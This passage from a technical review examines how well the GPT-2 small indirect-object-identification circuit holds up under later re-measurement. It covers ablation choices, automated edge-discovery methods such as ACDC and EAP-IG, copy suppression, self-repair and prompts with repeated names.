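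I think the percentages change mostly because the score depends on the test as well as the circuit, rather than because the circuit is wrong. In Shi and colleagues' test, the circuit falls short of the model on about three prompts in four, while in Miller and colleagues' position-specific test, it overshoots on more than half. Both tests use the same heads, so the difference must come from the tests. X-Proportion shows that the score can change with the test even when the circuit is known to be right.

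But the second reading can't fully explain the spread across prompts or the failure to reproduce errors, since both appear even when the test is held fixed. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, the hand-made circuit and three automated ones kept at least 97% of the model's correct choices under mean ablation. When GPT-2 small chose the wrong name, though, the hand-made circuit made the same choice only 15% of the time, and the best of the four did so 42% of the time. Whatever causes these errors is mostly outside the circuit or is lost in the averaging. Error reproduction also varies with the test, but it remained incomplete under resampling. EAP-IG, an automated method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients, produced a circuit of 6,498 edges that still missed about half of the errors. This fits with the greedy search in the original paper, which had already shown that the list of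 heads was incomplete.

After the re-measurements, the claim that these heads matter still holds, but the claim that the circuit can stand in for GPT-2 small on any given prompt is much weaker. The 87% is still correct for the test that produced it, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the circuit explains, although readers have often been tempted to read it that way.

Some findings are less sensitive to the choice of ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested ways to identify the backup heads in the IOI circuit, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. A ranking that accounts for what each head does once others are ablated scored between 0.94 and 0.97 across zeros, means, resampling and noise. Researchers can check how much a result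 depends on the replacement value by repeating the experiment with another one, and some now do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with means, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of heads under removal and under patching in two directions, without assuming that all three tests should identify the same circuit.

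## Do automated edge methods find the IOI circuit again?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, deciding after each patching experiment which path to patch next. If an algorithm that follows a fixed rule and has no information about name movers finds the same heads, the circuit is less likely to reflect where the researchers happened to look. Automated searches have mostly found the heads at the core of the circuit but have done worse on the rest. Agreement with the original list of heads has also turned out to be weaker evidence than it first seemed.

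### ACDC

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the whole model and deletes edges. For the IOI task, it needs a set of normal prompts, a matching set of ABC prompts and a threshold τ. It then proceeds like this:

1. Keep every edge, and sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
2. Take the next node in this order and list the edges that enter it.
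3. Remove one of these edges provisionally by giving it its activation from the ABC prompt, and measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. After testing every edge into the node, return to step 2, until no nodes are left.

With G for the full model and H for the graph as it stands, ACDC deletes an edge if

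KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ

ACDC deletes edges permanently, so each later test runs on a model without them. This matters when two components, A and B, do the same job and either is enough. Deleting A does no damage, so ACDC deletes it. Deleting B would then do a lot of damage, so ACDC keeps it. The final circuit contains only one of the two, and the order of testing determines which. The threshold also limits the damage from each deletion, but not the total damage from thousands of them.

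The run that Conmy and colleagues chose to illustrate used 50 prompts from one template and a τ of 0.0575. ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. Nine heads drawn at random from GPT-2 small's 144 would all be in that circuit about once in 18 million draws. The run is therefore good evidence that these nine heads matter, at least on this template, and Conmy and colleagues report that the nine are sufficient for the task. The run gives no evidence about what each head does, because ACDC only tests whether an edge can be removed.

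The run also left out 17 of the 26 heads. The nine it found come from three of the seven classes, but the paper's appendix is inconsistent about which three. One passage lists the previous token, S-inhibition and name mover heads. According to the next, the run did not find the previous token heads. There are only seven S-inhibition and name mover heads, so at least two of the nine must belong to another class.

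At the higher threshold, ACDC missed the negative name movers. At a much lower threshold (0.00398), it kept 443 of 32,923 edges and recovered the negative heads and the previous token heads, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues did not list, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference instead of minimising KL divergence, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold, because removing them increases the logit difference.

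To summarise recovery over all thresholds, Conmy and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 if a method separates the published circuit's edges perfectly from the others and about 0.5 if it guesses. They compared ACDC with two older pruning methods that they had adapted. Subnetwork Probing learns by gradient descent which components to keep, and HISP ranks components by a gradient-based score. For the edges of the IOI circuit, the results were:

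| What the search optimised | Replacement value | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | ABC prompt | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Logit difference | ABC prompt | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| KL divergence | Zero | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Logit difference | Zero | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC does best in the first row and is close to chance in the last two. HISP, the crudest of the three methods, hardly changes from row to row. A researcher without the published circuit could not have used this table to choose the right settings.

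### Estimating every edge from gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate from gradients, called edge attribution patching (EAP). The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes very slightly. EAP assumes that this rate holds all the way from the normal activation to the corrupted one:

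effect of an edge ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

Here e_clean and e_corr are the edge's activations on the normal and corrupted prompts, and L is the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference. Syed and colleagues averaged the scores over many prompt pairs and kept the edges with the largest absolute values.

On the IOI task, edges in the published circuit tended to score further from zero than other edges, and only six edges outside the circuit scored beyond ±0.25. The researchers also compared how well EAP and ACDC recovered the circuits for IOI, greater-than and a task in which a small model completes Python documentation. EAP had a higher AUC than ACDC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence was better on the third.

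EAP scores every edge in the intact model, so it handles redundancy differently from ACDC. If either A or B is enough on its own, a small change to one has little effect while the other is working. Both can then score near zero, so EAP may leave out both.

The underlying problem is saturation, which a function of one variable can illustrate. Let f(a) = min(a, 1), so the output rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. The clean value of a is 2 and the corrupted value is 0.

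- **Actual patching:** the output changes by f(0) − f(2) = −1.
- **Gradient at the clean value:** f is flat at 2, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0.
- **Average gradient along the path:** the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average is 0.5, and the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1.

EAP would discard this edge although the output depends on it. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore averaged the gradients (Michael Hanna had also led the greater-than paper, with other co-authors). Their method borrows from integrated gradients, an older technique for finding out which parts of an input matter, and is called EAP-IG. It scores the edge from node u to node v as

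(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) × (sum over k = 1 to m of ∂L/∂z_v, measured at the input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Here, z_u and z′_u are the outputs of node u on the clean and the corrupted prompt, z_v is the input to node v, and x and x′ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. The model runs on m blends of the two inputs (Hanna and colleagues used five), the last of which is the clean prompt. In the toy example, the gradients at five evenly spaced values of a (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives an estimate of −0.8.

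EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, which EAP cannot. EAP takes gradients on the clean prompt, where the intact model's divergence from itself is zero. That is the lowest possible value, so all the gradients are zero too. EAP-IG uses blended inputs, where the gradients are usually nonzero.

The toy example makes EAP-IG look more accurate than it may be in practice, because it assumes that the activation moves evenly as the input changes. EAP-IG blends the inputs, and an activation deep in the network may move very unevenly. Suppose a = 2s², where s is the share of the clean input in the blend. Then a stays below 1 until s is about 0.71, so the average gradient is 0.71 and the estimate is −1.41, even with many steps. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, proposed weighting each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step. The resulting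 quantity, called conductance, is −1 again. They named their method CEAP and proved that when several branches add up to the output, conductance always ranks them by their true effects, while integrated gradients may not.

On the IOI task, averaging the gradients did not help much. Hanna and colleagues corrupted 1,000 prompts by replacing the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. They scaled faithfulness so that 0 is the full model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 is its performance on clean ones. Circuits built from actual activation patching quickly rose above 0.8 as they added edges, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. On the other tasks, EAP-IG matched or outperformed EAP, sometimes by a lot. The shortfall on IOI appeared only when the edge scores were based on logit difference, not KL divergence, so the choice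 of loss mattered more here than averaging the gradients to correct for saturation.

### Overlap with the published circuit

Recovery scores such as AUC measure how much a new circuit overlaps with the published one. Hanna and colleagues tested whether overlap implies faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the IOI circuit found by hand had a faithfulness of 0%, meaning it did no better than the full model does on corrupted prompts.

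This is possible because a list of heads does not specify how they are connected. On subject-verb agreement, another task in the paper, EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. The published IOI circuit lists no MLPs, so comparing nodes with it would not reveal such a gap. The paper doesn't identify which edges the 0% circuit lacked, but a missing connection like this would be enough to produce that score.

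Overlap can also be too strict, because an algorithm scores lower for correctly leaving out an unnecessary edge or correctly including a head the original researchers missed. In Shi and colleagues' test, about a fifth of the edges in the reference version of the IOI circuit were removable. Heads 9.2 and 11.11 count as false positives in ACDC's results, but the IOI paper's completeness test had shown that something was missing from its list of heads. We cannot tell from overlap alone whether the algorithm or the list is wrong about these two heads.

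The larger problem is that the comparison is circular, because researchers use the published circuit to decide whether a method works and then treat the method's agreement as support for the circuit. Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence partly because it recovered circuits that other researchers had found, so the setting in which ACDC agrees best with the IOI paper was not chosen independently of those circuits. They acknowledge that their "ground truth" probably contains unnecessary edges and lacks important ones. Syed and colleagues make a similar point about human-found circuits, and add that researchers cannot apply this test to a task they do not yet understand.

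IOI has since become a standard trial for new methods. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe CircuitKIT, a software library with 13 discovery algorithms. They have tested six of these on several families of models:

| Algorithm | How it chooses components | Needs corrupted prompts |
|---|---|---|
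| EAP | Gradient at one input | Yes |
| EAP-IG | Average gradient on a straight line between two inputs | Yes |
| EAP-GP | Average gradient on a path that adapts to the model | Yes |
| ACDC | Deletes edges one at a time | Yes |
| IBCircuit | Learns a mask that keeps performance with few components | No |
| CD-T | Splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the layers | No |

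The other seven methods have been validated only on IOI in GPT-2. If people trust a method only after it does well on IOI, its later agreement with the IOI circuit adds little evidence.

Agreement with the original circuit would be stronger evidence if it came from IBCircuit or CD-T. Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts throughout, and ACDC's best result also uses them, so both searches miss the same components, such as those that detect that a name should come next. IBCircuit and CD-T don't need a second set of prompts, so they wouldn't necessarily miss these components.

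The two searches are very unlikely to have agreed on the nine heads from the illustrated run by chance. But their agreement supports only the claim that these heads matter, because searches that use similar interventions could both miss the same components.

### When the estimate is wrong

EAP and its successors only estimate the effects of patching. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with actual patching and found a weak relationship, with an R² of 0.27. They ran this comparison on the Python documentation task, using a four-layer model without MLPs because it was small enough to patch every edge, so the figure is not a result about GPT-2, though it is sometimes taken as one. They read the fitted line's slope of 0.53 as EAP overestimating effects by about a factor of two, but noisy estimates would also flatten the line, so the factor is uncertain.

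EAP is a rough approximation, yet it recovered published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, which surprised Syed and colleagues. Either a rough ranking is enough to pick out most of the edges, or measuring more accurately does not increase overlap with a hand-made list. Hanna and colleagues' results in GPT-2 small fit the first explanation. On each task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those from actual patching, and EAP's correlation was lower. Over all edges, though, EAP's ranking was closer to the one from patching. EAP-IG's ranking was generally closer only among the top 50 or so edges, which most affect whether a small circuit works.

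For single heads on the IOI task, there are more exact figures. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect of changing an activation by δ as

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second term uses H, the matrix of second derivatives, to measure how the gradient changes along δ, and it depends on everything between the patched component and the output. Earlier corrections used only the curvature at the component itself, which differed from the full curvature by a factor of 2 to 66 and was almost uncorrelated with it. Zhang and Wang computed the whole second term. They also tried dividing δ into several small steps and correcting the estimate at each one.

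To measure the error, they took the five components with the largest true effects, averaged the absolute errors and divided by the range of true effects. On IOI prompts in GPT-2, the errors were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 18.07% |
| One second-order correction | 12.00% |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 3.30% |
| Second-order correction in five steps | 2.97% |

The error for head 4.11 was larger than the average. The head had the seventh-largest effect of all heads by actual patching, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. One second-order correction raised it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also compared the top 20 heads under each method. Attribution patching missed one of the 20, while the corrected version found them all.

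Zhang and Wang call head 4.11 a duplicate token head, but in the IOI paper it is one of only two previous token heads. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads by attribution would have lost half of that class and might have doubted the whole route through the induction heads. Head 4.11 acts early, and its signal must pass through several other heads before it reaches the name movers. This may be why a linear estimate does so badly, although the paper does not test this for head 4.11.

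Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign that requires no patching. They divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate and recommend a closer look when the ratio exceeds 0.3. For 4.11 the ratio was 1.32, so if the correction has the right sign, it raises the estimate to 2.32 times its old value, still only about half of the true effect.

Second-order corrections can fail too. On the IOI task in Pythia-410M, another small language model, a single correction increased the error from 22% to 47%, while five smaller steps reduced it to 18%. A single correction would also do nothing for min(a, 1) at a = 2, where the gradient and its rate of change are both zero. Since Zhang and Wang scored heads and neurons instead of edges, EAP's error for individual IOI edges could be quite a bit larger or smaller.

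A less flattering result for integrated gradients comes from Zheng, He and colleagues (2027), in *S3martCirc*, a paper prepared for a 2027 conference. They used several methods to select a few dozen nodes in GPT-2 for the IOI task, masked those nodes and measured how far the model's accuracy fell:

| Method | Nodes in the circuit | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 39 | −70.71% ± 25.89 |
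| Attribution patching | 48 | −12.73% ± 8.01 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 38 | −0.17% ± 0.24 |

If the table is taken at face value, the circuit from integrated gradients is irrelevant to the task, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Wang's error of 3.30% for the most important components. One difference is that Zheng and colleagues also treated single MLP neurons as nodes. GPT-2 small has 36,864 of these and only 144 heads, so a short list can easily fill up with neurons that matter little. Zheng and colleagues also used the three methods as baselines for their own new method, and averaged each figure over only three runs. Masking is a poor test on this task because the backup heads can take over. The table is better evidence that results depend on how a method is set up than that averaging gradients makes a method worse.

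### How much the circuits vary

The circuit a method finds also depends on the prompts. In 2025, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that EAP-IG can return quite different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution. Wu and colleagues followed up by studying this effect for IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement.

For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and ran the discovery method on each sample. They compared the resulting circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 1,000 edges with 800 in common would score 0.67. Across the tasks and four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and often more, with similar faithfulness. Some of the instability therefore comes from how EAP-IG scores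 edges, and a better scoring method reduces it.

Seth and colleagues, by contrast, describe the circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP as highly stable when the data are resampled. This may not conflict with the CircuitKIT results, because CircuitKIT's scores are for nodes or neurons, and the same heads can reappear with different edges between them. Circuits generally overlap more in their nodes than in their edges. When Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits of different tasks, every pair had a Jaccard index of at least 0.25 for nodes, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 for edges.

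Changing the wording alters the circuit more than drawing new prompts does. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared them across templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. They report that IOI circuits also depend on the template in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and cite a 2026 paper in which Franco, Tassis and colleagues found template dependence with a different discovery method. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase any task in countless ways.

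This conclusion goes further than the evidence on IOI. The same name movers could do the same job in every template even if the edges overlap little. But low overlap does affect how we should interpret the published circuit. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates, so their 26 heads may be a mixture of several overlapping circuits, some of which no single prompt uses in full. The illustrated ACDC run used one template. If templates differ as much as Wu and colleagues suggest, we should not expect an accurate search on one of them to return all 26 heads, and leaving out some of the 17 missing heads may not have been a mistake.

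Miller and colleagues counted the variation in faithfulness from prompt to prompt against the circuit, but Wu and colleagues are less concerned about it. The variation remained when they found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over prompts is not the main cause. Very bad scores usually occurred on prompts where the full model's preference was close to zero, which inflates the faithfulness ratio. The absolute mismatch between circuit and model was smaller on these prompts. This pattern was largely consistent across the IOI templates in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

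That explanation is convincing for single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, but it is a weaker defence against more moderate variation. According to Wu and colleagues, the edges left out of the circuit carry a larger share of the total effect when the model's preference is weak. If so, the circuit really does account for a smaller share of the model's behaviour on those prompts, even though the missing part is small in absolute terms.

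## Do the IOI heads carry out the algorithm the paper described?

Wang and colleagues named each class of heads for a job and claimed that together the jobs form an algorithm: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The automated searches didn't test whether the heads do those jobs or whether the model follows that algorithm. A head could matter for the task while doing something much broader than its name suggests. Even if every head did its named job, the model could still depart from the algorithm on sentences the researchers never tried. Later work has found examples of both problems.

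### Copy suppression in head 10.7

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, were the oddest part of the circuit because they attend to the right name and then lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, and found that the head acts on tokens in general, not only names. When earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

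In the IOI task, earlier layers are about to copy "Mary", which is the right answer, so the head looks harmful. On ordinary text the copied token is often wrong, and the head lowers the model's loss.

Much of the evidence comes from the weights. To test what the head writes, McDougall and colleagues calculated how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change the logits. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten the head suppressed most. To test where the head attends, they gave it a query that stands for "the model is predicting this token" and compared it with the keys for all tokens. The same token was the best match in 95.72% of cases. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to read out predictions, so a head that only matches identical tokens might have passed this test. The researchers therefore repeated the test with ordinary token embeddings on both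 sides. The match was much weaker, which suggests the head responds to predictions and not just to repetition.

These tests use idealised inputs of one token each. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything from its direct effect on the output except copy suppression. The head kept its contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. Of each contribution, it kept only the part that lowered the logit of the attended token. The share explained is

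1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression left) / (KL divergence with the head's direct effect mean-ablated)

where both divergences are from the normal model's output, averaged over the text. It came to 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens it draws on gave 95.2%. In the 1% of cases where ablating the head matters most, copy suppression explained 88.1%.

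The 95.2% is a little high because this test keeps the head's real attention weights and only filters the tokens. A stricter version, which rebuilt the queries from predicted tokens, recovered less. McDougall and colleagues also do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a token, or how strongly. Still, 76.9% on general text is much harder to get than a good score on one family of templates.

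Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads hedge against confident mistakes. Head 10.7 does make the output less confident overall, but McDougall and colleagues leave open whether it formed for that reason or to correct naive copying by earlier layers. They also found that on repeated sequences of random tokens, 10.7 suppressed the continuation that an induction head would predict. It scored higher than any other head in GPT-2 small on both this test and copy suppression in the IOI task. The label "negative name mover" therefore describes what the head does in one task. The 76.9% applies only to 10.7, although 11.10 behaves similarly on IOI prompts.

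### Self-repair and the backup heads

Copy suppression also partly explains why ablating all three name movers did so little damage, the surprising result that led to the discovery of the backup name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of "Mary" because the name movers raise it. When the name movers are ablated, these heads suppress "Mary" less, which restores some of the lost logit difference even if no backup head takes over.

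McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair came from each component after the name movers. They took each component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y), then divided the change (y − x) by the sum of the changes over all these components. The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the repair.

McDougall and colleagues multiplied the name movers' output weights with the later heads' query and key weights to see how a copied name affects attention. When a name mover copies "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" more and the backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers removes this effect, so the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy the name. This fits the role that Wang and colleagues gave the backup heads and adds a reason why they take over.

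It is still unclear exactly what triggers the backup heads, but most of them must respond to something in the name movers' output other than the residual stream direction that represents predicting "Mary". McDougall and colleagues passed the changes from the ablation into the later heads' queries, once with only this direction and once with everything except it. Leaving the direction out made little difference to most backup heads.

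Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads arose from dropout. Dropout may have influenced GPT-2, but it now looks unnecessary for self-repair. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers compensate for ablated ones even in language models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on general text in several families of models. They also found self-repair, but it was partial, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overcompensated. Part of it came from the final normalisation layer, which rescales what remains after a head is removed.

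This makes the term "backup" slightly misleading, because it suggests that these heads exist in case the name movers fail. Training never removed GPT-2's name movers as a group, and this kind of compensation seems to be common in language models.

### What the S-inhibition heads pass on

The S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", mainly through a signal about position. Later researchers disagreed about how to look for such a signal.

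A common method is to search for a direction within an activation. Researchers patch only the part of the activation that lies along this direction. If the output changes as though the names had traded places, they conclude that the direction carries the position. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this can go wrong, with IOI as one of their cases. A small example shows the problem:

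1. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on where a name stood, but no later component reads it. The second affects the output but is always 0.
2. Take the activation (1, 0) from one prompt and patch it into a prompt with (−1, 0), but only along the diagonal direction (1, 1).
3. The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). The patched activation is therefore (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).
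4. The second coordinate is now active, so the output changes, although this coordinate was 0 in both prompts.

In the unpatched model, nothing carries the position to the output, but the patch makes it seem that the diagonal does. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

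Both sides of the dispute can accept that the S-inhibition heads send a position signal. Makelov and colleagues also presented IOI as a success for the method, since the known circuit indicates where that signal should be. But if a search finds a "position direction" elsewhere in the model, the effect of patching it is not enough to show that the model uses it.

It was also unclear what the "position" signal encodes. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) split the output of attention layers into features using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. These features are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. The researchers found that the signal depends on whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". In "When Mary and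 John went to the store", the name before "and" is also the first name, and the name after it is the second, so ordinary IOI prompts cannot separate the two descriptions.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, arrived at a related description without sparse autoencoders. Their method, ACC++, starts with one head that attends from one token to another. It splits the head's QK matrix into pairs of matching directions and lists what every earlier component contributes along each pair. It then removes the most influential contributions one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. ACC++ treats the removed contributions as the signals that caused the head to attend there, and repeats the procedure for the heads that produced them. It needs only one run of the model and no second prompt, and it finds a separate circuit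 for each prompt.

In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two clean groups by the order of the names, but they did not group clearly by the 15 finer templates. Many signals were the same in both groups, but the signals that name mover 9.9 received at the final token were quite different between the groups. Their cosine similarity was negative, so they partly point in opposite directions.

In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the right name comes first, as in the Mary-and-John sentence, the "second item" label would point to the wrong person. The signals in those sentences have vaguer descriptions, such as tokens in structures that mirror an earlier element.

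If these descriptions are right, head 9.9 sometimes finds the answer by looking for the second name, not only by avoiding the repeated one. The model would still need to detect which name was repeated to determine whether the second name is the right one. So the first two steps of the algorithm could remain while the last becomes "output the second name" in half of the templates.

The descriptions are the weakest part of this evidence. A language model wrote them after reading passages where the signal was strong, and a test then checked whether they fit those passages better than random ones. The descriptions passed for 63% of the 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. Their method also establishes what causes a head's attention, which is not quite the same as what causes the answer. It does not trace what led an MLP to produce a signal.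 The division into two groups does not depend on the descriptions and is much better supported.

### When both names are repeated

If both names occur twice, the algorithm drops both and has nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues used such prompts to make GPT-2 small fail, but they tested only the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested the circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using two kinds of prompt, with 200 of each. The DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object a second time by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. The TripleIO prompts add a third mention, "Mary sat on a bench".

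| Logit difference | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit outperforms the full model on prompts where the circuit should fail. On TripleIO, the circuit's logit difference is 2.6 times the full model's.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the published circuit, the duplicate token and induction heads keep their real output at the second "John", but the test replaces their output at the second "Mary" with an average. The later heads therefore get no sign that "Mary" is also a repeat, so the ablation in effect determines which name the circuit drops. They call this S2 hacking, after their abbreviation for the second mention of the subject. It is easiest to see in S-inhibition head 8.6, which attends about equally to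 the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model but gives "John" more than twice as much attention in the circuit.

They then restored the routes from the second "Mary" into the duplicate token and previous token heads. This added 10 edges to the original 110 for DoubleIO, and 20 for TripleIO. The circuit's logit difference fell to a little under 80% of the full model's in both cases. When they repeated the path patching on the new prompts, they found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads.

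Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, but not for the published circuit, which scores 2.6 times as high as the model and so does not describe the model. The complete overlap between the old and new lists of heads is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search for additional edges started from the original 26 heads.

How the full model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even when nothing is ablated, which may be why the model usually gets the answer right. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous token head 2.2 also affects the choice. It attends mainly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary". This is puzzling, because if 2.2 marks "Mary" more strongly, the induction heads should detect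 the repeated "Mary" more easily and the model should do worse. The researchers leave the details to future work.

#### A park named Mary

A smaller test from August 2026 used prompts that repeated a person's name without referring to that person again. It had 128 matched pairs of prompts, built from 8 templates and 16 pairs of names. One prompt in each pair was like "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", and the other replaced the repeated name with a neutral word, as in "Cedar Park".

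The extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.84 across pairs. The fall is statistically significant (p = 0.0024) but tiny next to the effect of the adversarial prompts from 2022:

| Extra mention of "Mary" | Logit difference | Right name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary had a good day" (2022) | 3.55 to 1.23 | 99.3% to 76.6% |
| "Mary was happy" (2024) | 3.48 to 2.12 | Not counted |
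| "Mary Park" (2026) | Down by 0.23 | 95.4% to 94.5% |

For the second row, Nainani and colleagues report that the model is right about 89% of the time. This figure seems to be the average logit difference converted into a probability, not a count of correct answers, since 1 / (1 + e^−2.12) is 0.89.

The contrast with 2022 appears in the S-inhibition heads, not the duplicate token heads. At the "Mary" in "Mary Park", the duplicate token heads put 53% to 57% of their attention on the earlier "Mary", about as much as they do for a repeated subject. The S-inhibition heads attended to both the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the 2022 prompts, but in the park prompts their attention mostly stayed on "John", although two of them shifted noticeably. So a repeated name can trigger the duplicate token heads without being dropped. For the name to be dropped, the S-inhibition heads must also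 attend to it, and the published algorithm does not specify when they will.

The most likely reason for the contrast is grammatical. In "Mary had a good day", Mary is a person and the subject of her own sentence, as John is later, whereas in "Mary Park" the name only modifies a noun. But the two tests also used different templates and control prompts, and the model's accuracy before the extra mention was already lower in 2026. The August test did not patch any activations, so it does not establish what keeps the S-inhibition heads on "John". A straightforward next step would be to test both kinds of mention in the same templates.

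One result of the August test was unexplained. The negative name movers shifted their attention towards the "Mary" in "Mary Park" much more than the ordinary name movers did. Copy suppression may explain this. If these heads attend to earlier occurrences of whatever the model is about to predict, a second "Mary" gives them another place to attend.

### When the algorithm has a clear answer

Prompts with two repeated names are a slightly unfair test, because the algorithm was never meant for them. Failures on prompts where it does give an answer are more informative. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured GPT-2 small's accuracy on several variants, with 500 prompts each:

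| Variant | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right name first | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | 98.8% |
| Right name second | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | 99.6% |
| Letters | The second example with "Person X" for John and "Person Y" for Mary, ending in "to Person" | 99.8% |
| Passive | "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given drink by" | 94.8% |
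| Both names repeated | The first example with "Mary was talking on the phone" between its two clauses | 68.4% |
| Three people | Mary, John and Sam go to the store, then "John and Mary gave a drink to" | 60.8% |

The passive prompts support the algorithm. "Mary" is still the right answer, but she is now the giver, so the model cannot be following a rule to name the recipient. A rule to output the name that occurs once gives the right answer in both cases.

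The results on prompts with three people are evidence against the heads carrying out the algorithm the paper described. In these prompts, "John" and "Mary" each occur twice and "Sam" once. The algorithm removes every repeated name, so it gives "Sam", but GPT-2 small gets only 60.8% of the prompts right. Its method for handling one repeated name evidently does not extend reliably to two.

#### Circuits that do not transfer

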